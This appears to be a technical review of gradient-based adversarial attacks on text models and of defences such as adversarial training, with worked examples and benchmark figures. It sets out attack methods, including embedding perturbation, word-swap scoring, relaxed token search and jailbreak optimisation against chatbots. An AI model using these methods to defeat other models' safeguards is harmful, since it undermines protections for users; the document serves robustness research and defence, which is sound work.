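# Gradient-based attacks on text models, and adversarial training compared with other defences

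## Embeddings, gradients and what robustness means for text

A text model is a neural network that takes written language as its input. Some are classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Others are generative language models, such as those behind chatbots, which write a reply one piece at a time. Both kinds fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make the model go wrong. The problem predates modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites work from 2004 that fooled simple spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs using gradients, which describe how the model's error responds to small changes in the input.

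The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on damaging inputs paired with the correct answers. Other defences change the quantity that training minimises, without searching for damaging inputs, or change the model's structure or the way it reads its input. Researchers disagree about which of these works best on text. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a small change and what counts as a failure, which are both fairly simple to define for images but awkward to define for language.

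### From words to gradients

A network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its position in that vocabulary. The model uses this position to look up a row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, and the rest of the network receives no other information about the token. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) used a small film-review classifier whose table had a row of 128 numbers for each of 10,000 common words, plus one row for all other words. The reviews averaged about 71 words, so a typical review entered the network as about 9,000 numbers.

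From there on, everything is arithmetic on continuous quantities. A classifier computes one score per label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the result is, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each number that could change, the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Training computes the gradient with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. Papernot and colleagues point out that back-propagation can compute both gradients.

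Write s for all the embeddings of a text strung together, L for the loss and g for the gradient of L with respect to s. For a small change r,

L(s + r) ≈ L(s) + g · r.

Among all changes of length ε, r = εg/‖g‖, which points along the gradient g, raises this approximate loss most. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the gradient were (3, 4). The change (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1, would raise the loss by about 0.5. The change (0.08, −0.06) has the same length but would barely affect the loss. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied this formula to word embeddings and observed that in a space of many dimensions an average noise vector is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so random noise usually resembles the second change. A model can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail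 on a much smaller change chosen to raise the loss.

### Why a word is not a pixel

A standard attack on an image classifier changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, a limit that Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give as typical of the field's early problems. Thousands of these small changes together can change the predicted label, while a person looking at the picture sees nothing wrong. A word's position in the vocabulary can't be adjusted in the same way, because words at adjacent positions, such as 4,217 and 4,218, need not be similar.

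*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes two difficulties: there is no gradient with respect to a discrete input, and no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. Embeddings remove the first difficulty, because the attacker can differentiate with respect to the vectors, but they help much less with the second. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the nearest neighbours of "good" in their baseline model's embedding space, since the two adjectives fit the same sentences and a language model tends to give such words similar vectors. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that replacing every word with a near neighbour tends to produce badly formed sentences that look odd to a reader.

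The number of edits is no better as a measure of how much the meaning changes. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of inserting "not", a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning. Many edits can also leave the meaning unchanged. In an example from NIST, an attacker draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that would refuse the plain word answers the drawing. The two prompts mean the same thing but share almost no characters.

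The film-review table above has 10,001 rows in a space of 128 dimensions, so almost every point in that space corresponds to no word. If an attacker follows the gradient a short way from the embedding of "good", the resulting vector won't match any word. To produce text, the attacker has to move to one of the rows, and the nearest suitable row may be too far away for the straight-line approximation to hold. Attack algorithms for text differ largely in how they get from the gradient to an actual word.

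### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker can see

The perturbation set is the set of changed inputs that a defence has to withstand. Guo and colleagues define it generally as every x′ with ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ρ measures how noticeable a change is and ε is a threshold. In embedding space, it is usually a ball of radius ε around the original vectors. The radius is meaningful only relative to the scale of the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues saw that a model could make any perturbation of fixed size insignificant by learning very large embeddings, so they normalised the embeddings.

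The set can also consist of actual text, for example every version of a sentence in which each word is either the original or a listed synonym. Such a set is finite but far too large to check one version at a time. A sentence of 20 words with five options at each position has about 95 trillion versions. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, object to defences built on synonym lists because a defender should not count on knowing how the attacker will choose synonyms.

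How an attacker searches the set depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal states and can compute any gradient. A black-box attacker with scores sends queries and gets back logits or probabilities, which allows what NIST calls score-based attacks. The most restricted attacker sees only the final output, either a label or generated text, and can use what NIST calls decision-based attacks. NIST uses the term grey-box for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. NIST's white-box attacker also knows the training data, while *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models resist attack prompts, assumes an attacker who has the parameters and gradients but not the training data. White-box access is a strong assumption, which NIST makes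 mainly to test a system against the worst case.

An embedding-gradient attack uses the gradient with respect to the embeddings to choose its changes, so it needs white-box access to a model, though not necessarily the target. An attacker can compute gradients on a substitute model, turn the result into text and send it to a system whose weights are secret. A query-based attack uses no gradients and tries word or character changes until one works.

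Perturbed embeddings do not transfer between models. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that each model has its own embedding space and that commercial interfaces normally accept only natural language. Somebody who has downloaded an open model faces neither obstacle and can feed the network vectors that correspond to no word. Schwinn and colleagues did this with no limit on the size of the change. The term "embedding-gradient attack" therefore covers both attacks that produce text anybody could type and attacks that only a person running the model can carry out, which are rather different threats.

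### Two goals called robustness

A classifier is robust on a given input if its label stays correct under changes that preserve the input's meaning. If a critic rewrites a review from praise to complaint, the label should change, so the perturbation set must include only changes that should not affect the label. Rando and colleagues treat correct classification within a ball around an image as necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because a model that passes this test may still fail outside the ball.

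For generative models, the goal is instead to never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt. An input that elicits harmful output is called a jailbreak. Because any prompt is allowed, the attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of an original text, and Rando and colleagues conclude that these attacks have no meaningful bound. The attacker may add gibberish, invent a role for the model to play or spread the request over a long conversation. A defence can still train against a bounded set, but the bound is chosen for convenience and does not describe what attackers do. The goal depends on the task rather than the type of network, so a generative model used to label film reviews has the same goal as a classifier.

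The direction of the search also changes. Against a classifier, the attacker raises the loss on the correct label. Harmfulness has no differentiable formula, so attackers on generative models pick a stand-in, usually an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", and lower the loss on those words. Schwinn and colleagues rely on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has begun, but they also saw replies that drifted off and repeated one phrase.

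### Measuring success

Researchers often report three figures when they test classifiers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack causes the intended failure. For classifiers, these attempts normally include only inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack.

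Wang and Lin give an example using BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers still use as a standard test subject. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, BERT classified 1,667 of 1,821 test sentences correctly, a clean accuracy of 91.54%. TextFooler, a query-based attack that swaps words for synonyms, reduced this to 120 sentences, or 6.59%. The attack therefore overturned 1,547 of the 1,667 correct answers, a success rate of 92.8%.

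Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank models differently. Suppose one model has 95% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under attack, while another has 80% and 40%. The second has the lower attack success rate, 50% against about 56%, even though it is less accurate both with and without the attack. Wang and Lin call it misleading to report robustness without the clean baseline, so they left generative models with poor clean accuracy out of their comparison.

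For generative models, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Another language model usually judges what is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. Clean accuracy also has no exact counterpart for generative models. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a fair test also has to measure what the model can still do and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

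Each of these figures applies only to the attack that produced it. The same BERT model had 6.59% accuracy under TextFooler and 28.08% under TextBugger, another query-based attack, and a stronger attack than either might reduce it further. Accuracy under a given attack is thus an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack, and with some defences the limit is very loose. In gradient masking, attacks fail because the gradients or scores they use are misleading. In the standard wording, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the defence lacks "useful gradients" for the attacker to follow. The damaging inputs still exist, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that an attack adapted to the defence often finds them with little difficulty.

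### Three families of defence

At each training step, adversarial training searches for a perturbation that maximises the model's loss, then updates the model to reduce the loss on the worst one it finds. The search may change the embeddings directly or produce actual text.

Objective-based defences, which Wang and Lin call regularisation-based, change the loss instead of running the search. Label smoothing, for instance, trains a classifier to be less than fully confident in the correct label.

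Structural defences change the architecture, the embeddings or how the input is processed, for example by finding and correcting suspicious words before they reach the classifier.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) classifies defences differently, as adversarial training, perturbation control or certification. Perturbation control, which includes correcting suspicious words, overlaps heavily with the structural family. Certification proves that no change within a stated perturbation set can alter the model's answer. Defences with different mechanisms can offer this guarantee, so a certified method can belong to any of the three families.

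## How gradient-based attacks on text work

The gradient gives an attacker a direction in embedding space, but a model normally takes tokens as input. The attacker can skip the tokens and feed the model embeddings shifted in that direction. An attacker who needs real text can instead use the gradient to compare candidate words, or replace the choice of a word with probabilities that vary smoothly. All three methods can be worked through by hand for a classifier that reads one word and has two-number embeddings.

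### A one-word classifier

Suppose the classifier gives a one-word review the score z = w·e, where e is the word's embedding and w = (2, −1), and labels the review favourable when z is positive. If "favourable" is the correct label, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)). The word "good" has the embedding (1.0, 0.5), so its score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and its loss is 0.201.

The gradient of this loss with respect to e is −w/(1 + exp(z)), which is about (−0.365, 0.182) at "good". To increase the loss, an attacker should therefore lower the first number in e and raise the second, and a small change in the first affects the loss twice as much as an equal change in the second. The vocabulary also contains "fine" and "decent", which are both mild praise, so replacing "good" with either should leave the label the same. The estimated loss in the table is the loss at "good" plus the gradient times the change in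 embedding.

| Point | Embedding | Distance from "good" | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1.0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| "fine" | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.371 |
| "decent" | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.474 |
| Worst point within radius 0.5 | (0.553, 0.724) | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.520 |

### Moving the embeddings

The simplest attack takes one step of length ε along the gradient. With ε = 0.5, a step from "good" ends at about (0.553, 0.724), where the loss is 0.520. No other point in the ball has a higher loss, because the score is linear in e and the gradient points the same way everywhere. This point doesn't correspond to any word, and the label doesn't change, because z is still positive at 0.38. The line z = 0 is 1.5/√5 from "good", so flipping the label requires a radius of about 0.67.

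In a deep network the gradient turns as the embeddings move, and one long step can miss the worst point by a wide margin. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For a ball around the original embeddings, the update is

s(t+1) = Π[ s(t) + α g(t)/‖g(t)‖ ],

where α is the step length and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. With α = 0.2, the first two steps from "good" end 0.2 and 0.4 away. The third would end 0.6 away, at (0.463, 0.768), so the projection shortens the displacement to 0.5 and the search arrives at the worst point in the table.

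*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack on image classifiers. Their version uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which suits a perturbation set that limits the change to each pixel separately. They treat the older one-step attack as a crude way to solve the same maximisation problem.

PGD could stop at a poor local maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but the losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjecture that an attack using only gradients won't find a perturbation with much higher loss than PGD does, though they concede that isolated maxima with far higher loss could exist. These results on images give some reason to trust PGD inside a ball of embeddings.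 They don't support trusting a gradient search over actual words, because the attacker can't follow the gradient continuously there.

Both methods need the correct label, because the loss depends on it. Miyato and colleagues also describe a step that needs no label. Its aim is to find the change that most alters the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With no change, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction. They therefore first add a small random vector, then compute the gradient at that point and take a step of length ε along it.

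They used the perturbations in training to regularise the classifier, so that small changes in the embeddings would alter its output less. They did not present either step as a threat to a deployed system. A perturbation within the ball can shift every word's embedding slightly at once, whereas somebody editing a sentence changes a few words completely and leaves the rest alone.

### Scoring word swaps

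An attacker who needs real text can use the gradient to rank replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked this out for characters and then extended it to words. Write a token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its position in the vocabulary. Swapping token a for token b changes two entries of the list, so the first-order change in the loss is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. Since the list only selects a row of the embedding matrix, the derivative for any token equals its embedding times g, the gradient at that position in the text. The estimated change is therefore

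(e_b − e_a) · g.

For "fine" this gives (−0.3, 0.1) · (−0.365, 0.182) ≈ 0.128, and for "decent" about 0.182. Both estimates are too low because this loss curves upwards, and the error grows with distance, from 0.042 for "fine" to 0.090 for "decent". The estimates still rank the two words correctly, and the attacker uses only the ranking.

Papernot and colleagues had used a cruder rule in 2016. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as picking the word whose difference from the original best matches the gradient in sign, ignoring the sizes. In the example, this rule picks "fine", although "decent" does more damage. Moving from "good" to "fine" lowers the first number and raises the second, which matches both signs of the gradient, while moving to "decent" lowers both numbers and matches only one.

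The first-order score is useful because it takes little computation. A sentence of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 10,001 has 200,000 possible single swaps, and measuring each one exactly takes a run of the model. HotFlip estimates all of them with one forward run, one backward run and a small amount of multiplication. To make several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions, recomputes the gradient for each and adds up the estimated gains. They treat inserting or deleting a character as a series of swaps that shifts the rest of the word.

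This worked very well against a character-based classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. By changing up to 10% of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article switched the classifier's answer from World, with 57% confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. Such edits hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. A character-based model computes an embedding for any string, including a misspelling, and that embedding can be far from the original word's. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues found "moral" among the nearest neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local".

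Swapping words was much harder. To keep the meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues required a replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they ruled out changes to common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps changed the model's classification of only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Some of these successes were odd. In one very negative review, the attack worked by replacing "good" with the more positive "terrific".

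Wang and colleagues later kept the same score but allowed more swaps. They list the synonyms of every word in advance, find the highest-scoring synonym at each position and make the single best replacement. They repeat this until the label changes or they have replaced a quarter of the words. They report that their attacks are about as effective as the usual query-based ones and roughly 20 times faster than the fastest of them.

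Other results suggest that relying on the estimate makes an attack much weaker. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared HotFlip with a greedy search that queried the model for exact scores, and gave both the same candidate words. Against BERT on SST-2, HotFlip succeeded in 56.07% of attempts and the greedy search in 87.79%. Against RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, the figures were 23.30% and 91.12%. The estimate probably causes much of the gap, but some of it may arise because the two searches also choose positions in the text differently.

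Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack on generative language models, deals with this by combining the estimate with exact scores. The attacker computes first-order scores for possible replacements, draws a shortlist from the best of them, runs the model on the shortlisted texts and keeps the one with the best true loss. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new text and repeats the process. Each round takes one backward run plus one forward run per shortlisted text, far fewer runs than checking the whole vocabulary exactly. In the one-word classifier, the extra check would change nothing, because the estimate and the true loss both depend only on z and always rank words in the same order. In a deep network the two rankings can differ, so the swap with the best estimated score can turn out to be useless.

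### Turning the choice of word into probabilities

Scoring swaps keeps the text discrete throughout. Guo and colleagues instead made the choice itself continuous. For each position in the text, their attack holds one adjustable number per vocabulary item and converts these numbers into probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. The model then receives a weighted average of embeddings,

e(π) = Σ π_j e_j,

in place of the embedding of one token. When one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, this is an ordinary word. At any other setting it is a blend, and the loss changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so ordinary gradient methods apply.

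The attack needs to produce actual words rather than a blend of them. It therefore adds random noise to the adjustable numbers and divides by a temperature T before converting them into word weights, a technique known as the Gumbel-softmax. At low temperatures each noisy draw is close to a single word, and as T approaches zero the draws behave like samples from the underlying word probabilities. Guo and colleagues start with most of the probability on the original words and run 100 rounds of optimisation with 10 draws in each.

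The objective has two other terms. One is a fluency penalty on text to which a language model assigns low probability. The other penalises a loss of similarity to the original, measured by comparing a model's internal representations of both texts. Without the fluency penalty, the attack on a news item produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission", whereas with it the changed words were at least real words.

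The similarity penalty is less reliable. In one of Guo and colleagues' successful examples, the classifier had to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The attack changed "there is no assigned value" to "there is varying assigned value". They count this as preserving most of the meaning, but a careful reader would probably change their answer too.

An attack can also limit how many words it changes. In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, Xu, He and colleagues (2023) look for probabilities under which a sampled text rarely differs from the original in more than a set number of places. The number of changed words is not differentiable, so they replace it with a smooth penalty that grows as probability moves away from the original words.

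Xu and colleagues also compare how much computation the attacks need. For a text of 20 words with 50 options for each word and a limit of 5 changes, they count on the order of 1,250 model runs for a greedy search that tests every option, and about 250 for one that picks its positions with a gradient. The relaxed attack needs the same number of runs however many words or options there are, though each run takes longer on a longer text. At the settings of Guo and colleagues, it makes 1,000 draws, each requiring a forward and a backward run, so the search can need less computation for short texts. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues report 11.44 seconds per SST-2 sentence for the attack of Guo and colleagues and 1.03 seconds for TextFooler.

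Once the probabilities are fixed, the attacker can draw as many texts from them as needed and try them on another model. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and sent the samples to a BERT news classifier that returned only labels. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, with 107 queries on average. Hou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often when moved from one model to another. The two results are compatible because Guo and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 samples per input and stopped at the first one that worked on the new model.

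### What is lost on the way back to words

A continuous search can reach a loss that no text produces. In the one-word classifier, the worst point in the ball raises the loss from 0.201 to 0.520. The nearest word to that point is "fine", at a distance of 0.19, and its loss is 0.371, so rounding to the nearest word removes nearly half of the increase. Rounding also misses "decent", which raises the loss more than "fine" but lies 0.45 from the worst point and outside the ball. An attacker who compares words directly, as in HotFlip, finds "decent" at once.

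Optimising probabilities over words avoids rounding to a neighbour, but an attack that works on a blend of words may still fail on real text. Half "fine" and half "decent" gives the embedding (0.55, 0.45) and a loss of 0.420, a little under the average of the two words' losses. The blend is a fair guide in this example because the score is linear, so a blend's loss can never exceed that of its most damaging word. A deep network may go badly wrong on a blend even if it handles each word in it correctly, because it was trained only on whole words. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some sampled texts fail even when the optimisation has succeeded, and they draw up to 100 samples, stopping when one fools the model.

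Re-tokenising the text causes a smaller loss. The attack may choose the tokens "jui" and "cy", but the tokeniser splits "juicy" into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different embeddings. Guo and colleagues saw this in about 2% of tokens and measured their results on the re-tokenised text. Their method also can't insert or delete tokens, because the number of positions is fixed.

Hou and colleagues designed TextGrad to narrow the gap during the search instead of afterwards. It uses one set of probabilities to choose which positions to change and another to choose the candidate at each position. At every step it samples 20 actual texts from these probabilities, measures the loss on each and averages the resulting gradients. PGD then updates the probabilities, and the projection keeps them within the limit on changed words. At the end the attacker samples 20 more texts and keeps the most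 fluent one that succeeds, or restarts if none does. When Hou and colleagues removed the sampling from the gradient step, the attack success rate dropped by 6% to 14%, which is a fairly direct measure of how much less effective the attack is when it optimises blends instead of using actual texts.

With the sampling in place, TextGrad succeeded in 93.51% of attempts against BERT on SST-2, compared with 85.70% for the attack of Guo and colleagues and 87.79% for the greedy search. On news articles, however, a query-based attack that used a statistical model to choose its queries did slightly better, at 74.70% against TextGrad's 74.51%. The inventors of one of the competing attacks reported these figures in 2022, for small classifiers.

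Relaxed attacks are also sensitive to their settings. In Guo and colleagues' tests on news articles, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of about 97%. Hou and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.28% for the same attack on the same dataset. They had raised the weight on similarity to 200, the top of the range that Guo and colleagues searched, because lower values gave poor text. The target models and test samples may have differed too, but the heavier penalty probably explains much of the gap, since it leaves the attack less room to change the text. A relaxed attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalties used.

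### TextFooler and TextBugger

Most defence papers on classifiers test with attacks that use no gradients. Hou and colleagues describe query-based attacks as the main tool for measuring robustness on text. Two such attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, appear in most comparisons between defences.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler for an attacker who sees the predicted label and its confidence score. The attack first measures how much the prediction depends on each word by deleting words one at a time and recording how far the score for the correct label falls. It then works through the words from most to least important, skipping function words such as "the". For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms from a set of embeddings made for finding synonyms. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning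 too much according to a separate model.

The attacker queries the classifier with each remaining synonym. If any of them change the label, the attacker picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning and stops. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the synonym that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. In the one-word example, with both replacements on the synonym list, TextFooler would try "fine" and "decent" and keep "decent", which gives the lower confidence. It would then report failure, because the label hasn't changed and no words remain to be replaced.

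Longer texts give an attacker more words to choose from. On a set of film reviews averaging 215 words, Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to reduce BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, with 1,134 queries per review. On single sentences of about 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with 166 queries, but the attack had to change 16.7% of the words. The search is greedy and never revisits a word, so when TextFooler fails on a text, a different combination of the same synonyms may still fool the model.

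*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) lists TextBugger's five edits: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping characters, substituting something that looks similar and substituting a word with a similar meaning. The attacker finds the most important sentence, then the most important words within it, tries all five edits on each word and keeps the most damaging. TextBugger also has a white-box version that finds the important words from the model's derivatives, so readers cannot tell from the name alone whether the attacker had gradients. TextBugger is a different test from TextFooler because it includes misspellings. A defence that maps synonyms to a shared embedding may do well against TextFooler but fail on a word with two letters transposed, while a spelling corrector may do the reverse.

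## The case for adversarial training in text classifiers

Supporters of adversarial training argue that the most direct way to make a classifier withstand an attack is to train it on that attack. They add that the usual form of the method, which perturbs embeddings, needs neither a list of synonyms nor a new architecture. They also cite image classifiers, where researchers broke most rival defences in 2018 while adversarial training largely held up. By 2020, Huq and Pervin were calling it the most common defence for text. The methods behind that reputation date from 2016 to 2021, and their inventors tested them on small recurrent networks and on BERT and its relatives, so their measurements are now historical.

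### The worst-case objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, s + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, s the embeddings of a text, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and E the average over the data. The maximisation attacks the current model, and the minimisation trains it. Mądry and colleagues value this objective because it sets a precise goal. If the highest loss around a text is small, no change in the perturbation set can fool the model on that text. However, a search may miss the most damaging perturbation, so the true maximum may be higher than the loss it finds.

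Training on this objective requires the gradient of the highest loss with respect to θ, but changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) explains how to compute this gradient using Danskin's theorem (1967), by which the gradient of the maximum equals the gradient of the loss at the point where the maximum occurs. The change in the worst perturbation can be ignored because, at a maximum, a slight shift has no first-order effect on the loss. The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step there.

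The one-word classifier illustrates this. With w = (2, −1) and a ball of radius 0.5 around "good", the worst point is (0.553, 0.724), where the loss is 0.520. The gradient of that loss with respect to w is about (−0.224, −0.294), so a training step with a learning rate of 1 moves w to (2.224, −0.706). The worst point for the new w is (0.523, 0.651), where the loss is 0.402. An ordinary training step at the same learning rate, computed at "good" itself, would have reduced the worst-case loss only to 0.457.

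The theorem's conditions do not hold in practice, because a real network's loss has kinks where the gradient jumps and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway and saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training, which is good practical evidence but not a proof.

The success of adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the search for adversarial examples. When Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers on one-step attacks with a large radius, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples those attacks produced and had no robustness to PGD. With a small radius, one step was a reasonable substitute for PGD because the loss was close to linear within that radius. Network size also mattered, as some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

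### From regularisation to FreeLB

Miyato and colleagues brought adversarial training to text in 2016. They perturbed each input with a single gradient step and added the resulting loss to the ordinary loss. A version of the step that needs no labels let them train on unlabelled texts as well. On a set of film reviews, this version cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise always did worse than the chosen perturbations.

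"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" used adversarial training to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Because an attacker presumably could not reach the embedding layer, the paper describes the method as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary".

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, had the same aim, but their inner loop takes several steps. Standard PGD training runs the model forwards and backwards repeatedly to build one perturbation, then updates the parameters using only the final one. Each backward pass could also have produced a gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB collects those gradients:

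1. Draw a small random perturbation δ for the embeddings of each text in the batch.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards at s + δ to get two gradients, one for the parameters and one for δ. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
3. Move δ a distance α along its own gradient, and project it back into the ball if it has left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has made K passes, then update the parameters once with the total.

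With K = 3, the update averages the parameter gradients at the random starting point, after one ascent step and after two. The third ascent step comes too late to affect it. FreeLB also trains on the earlier, weaker perturbations, so it minimises a slightly different quantity from PGD training. Zhu and colleagues compare this to training on a batch K times larger and argue that the variety helps the model generalise.

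FreeAT, an earlier method for images, also reused the gradients but updated the parameters after every ascent step. Each perturbation was slightly out of date because it was based on the previous version of the model. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed until the inner loop ends. It also uses the same dropout mask for every ascent step. The mask is the random choice of which parts of the network to switch off during training, so changing it would make each step attack a different network.

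Zhu and colleagues expressly studied accuracy on clean text rather than security, and found that FreeLB raised BERT's average score on a standard set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. On images, by contrast, they report that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy by as much as 10% to 15%. A defence that also improves ordinary performance is easy to adopt, which probably helped adversarial training become the default for text, but better accuracy on clean text is not evidence that a model resists attacks.

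### Separate perturbations for separate tokens

FreeLB limits the total perturbation across a sentence and starts from fresh noise for every batch. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, objected that some words matter more to a task than others, and that a word often plays a similar role in different sentences. They kept FreeLB's loop but changed how it builds the perturbation.

TAVAT stores one perturbation for every token in the vocabulary. When "terrible" appears in a batch, its perturbation starts from the vector saved the last time the word appeared, and the method saves the new vector after K steps. Within a sentence, each token takes its own gradient step, and TAVAT then multiplies the result by

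n_i = ‖η_i‖ / max over j of ‖η_j‖,

where η_i is the perturbation of token i. If the longest perturbation in the sentence has length 0.2 and another has length 0.05, their factors are 1 and 0.25. Tokens that the attack hardly moves are thus held close to their original embeddings, and more of the permitted change goes to the others. A projection limits the total as before, and a second perturbation of the whole sentence, built as in FreeLB, runs alongside.

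On RTE, a small task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 63.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 74.0% with TAVAT. Li and Qiu then added the stored perturbations to BERT's original embeddings and trained the model in the ordinary way, which gave 72.0%. Much of TAVAT's benefit on this task therefore seems to come from better embeddings, which fits Miyato and colleagues' view of adversarial training as regularisation.

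Li and Qiu also ran one test of robustness, using TextFooler on film reviews. Accuracy under attack was 15.8% with TAVAT and 13.6% without it, a very small gain. Against TAVAT, the attack had to change 17.3% of the words, up from 6.1%, and needed nearly twice as many queries. But the test is weak evidence either way, because the figures for the undefended model are identical to those that Jin and colleagues had published for BERT, so Li and Qiu probably didn't train and attack a baseline of their own. They also report two different clean accuracies for TAVAT on the same dataset, 98.9% in this test and 95.7% elsewhere in the paper.

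### The image defences that broke in 2018

The strongest evidence for adversarial training as a security measure came from research on images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were presented as withstanding white-box attacks, but without a proof. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless.

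Athalye and colleagues worked around each obstacle. When a defence included a step they could not differentiate, they ran it normally in the forward pass and replaced it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. When a defence made random changes to the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The two other defences they tested kept their claimed robustness, and both were forms of adversarial training. The model trained with PGD still had 47% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs when the attack could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range. The other model had about 15% accuracy against changes half that size.

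One of the broken defences combined adversarial training with an encoding that turned each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Ordinary PGD can't run on these inputs, so the inventors trained against a substitute attack and reported 80% accuracy. The substitute was too weak for the training to work, and a better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below that of PGD training without the encoding.

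Zhu and colleagues cite the 2018 results when they describe PGD training as widely considered the most effective defence. The argument is persuasive for images but weaker for text. In the image tests, the attacker and the trainer used the same perturbation set. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on one measure of distance gives only limited robustness under another, and moving from a ball of embeddings to a list of synonyms is a much bigger change than switching measures. TextFooler also uses no gradients, so a text defence can't beat it merely by hiding them, although misleading confidence scores could have a similar effect.

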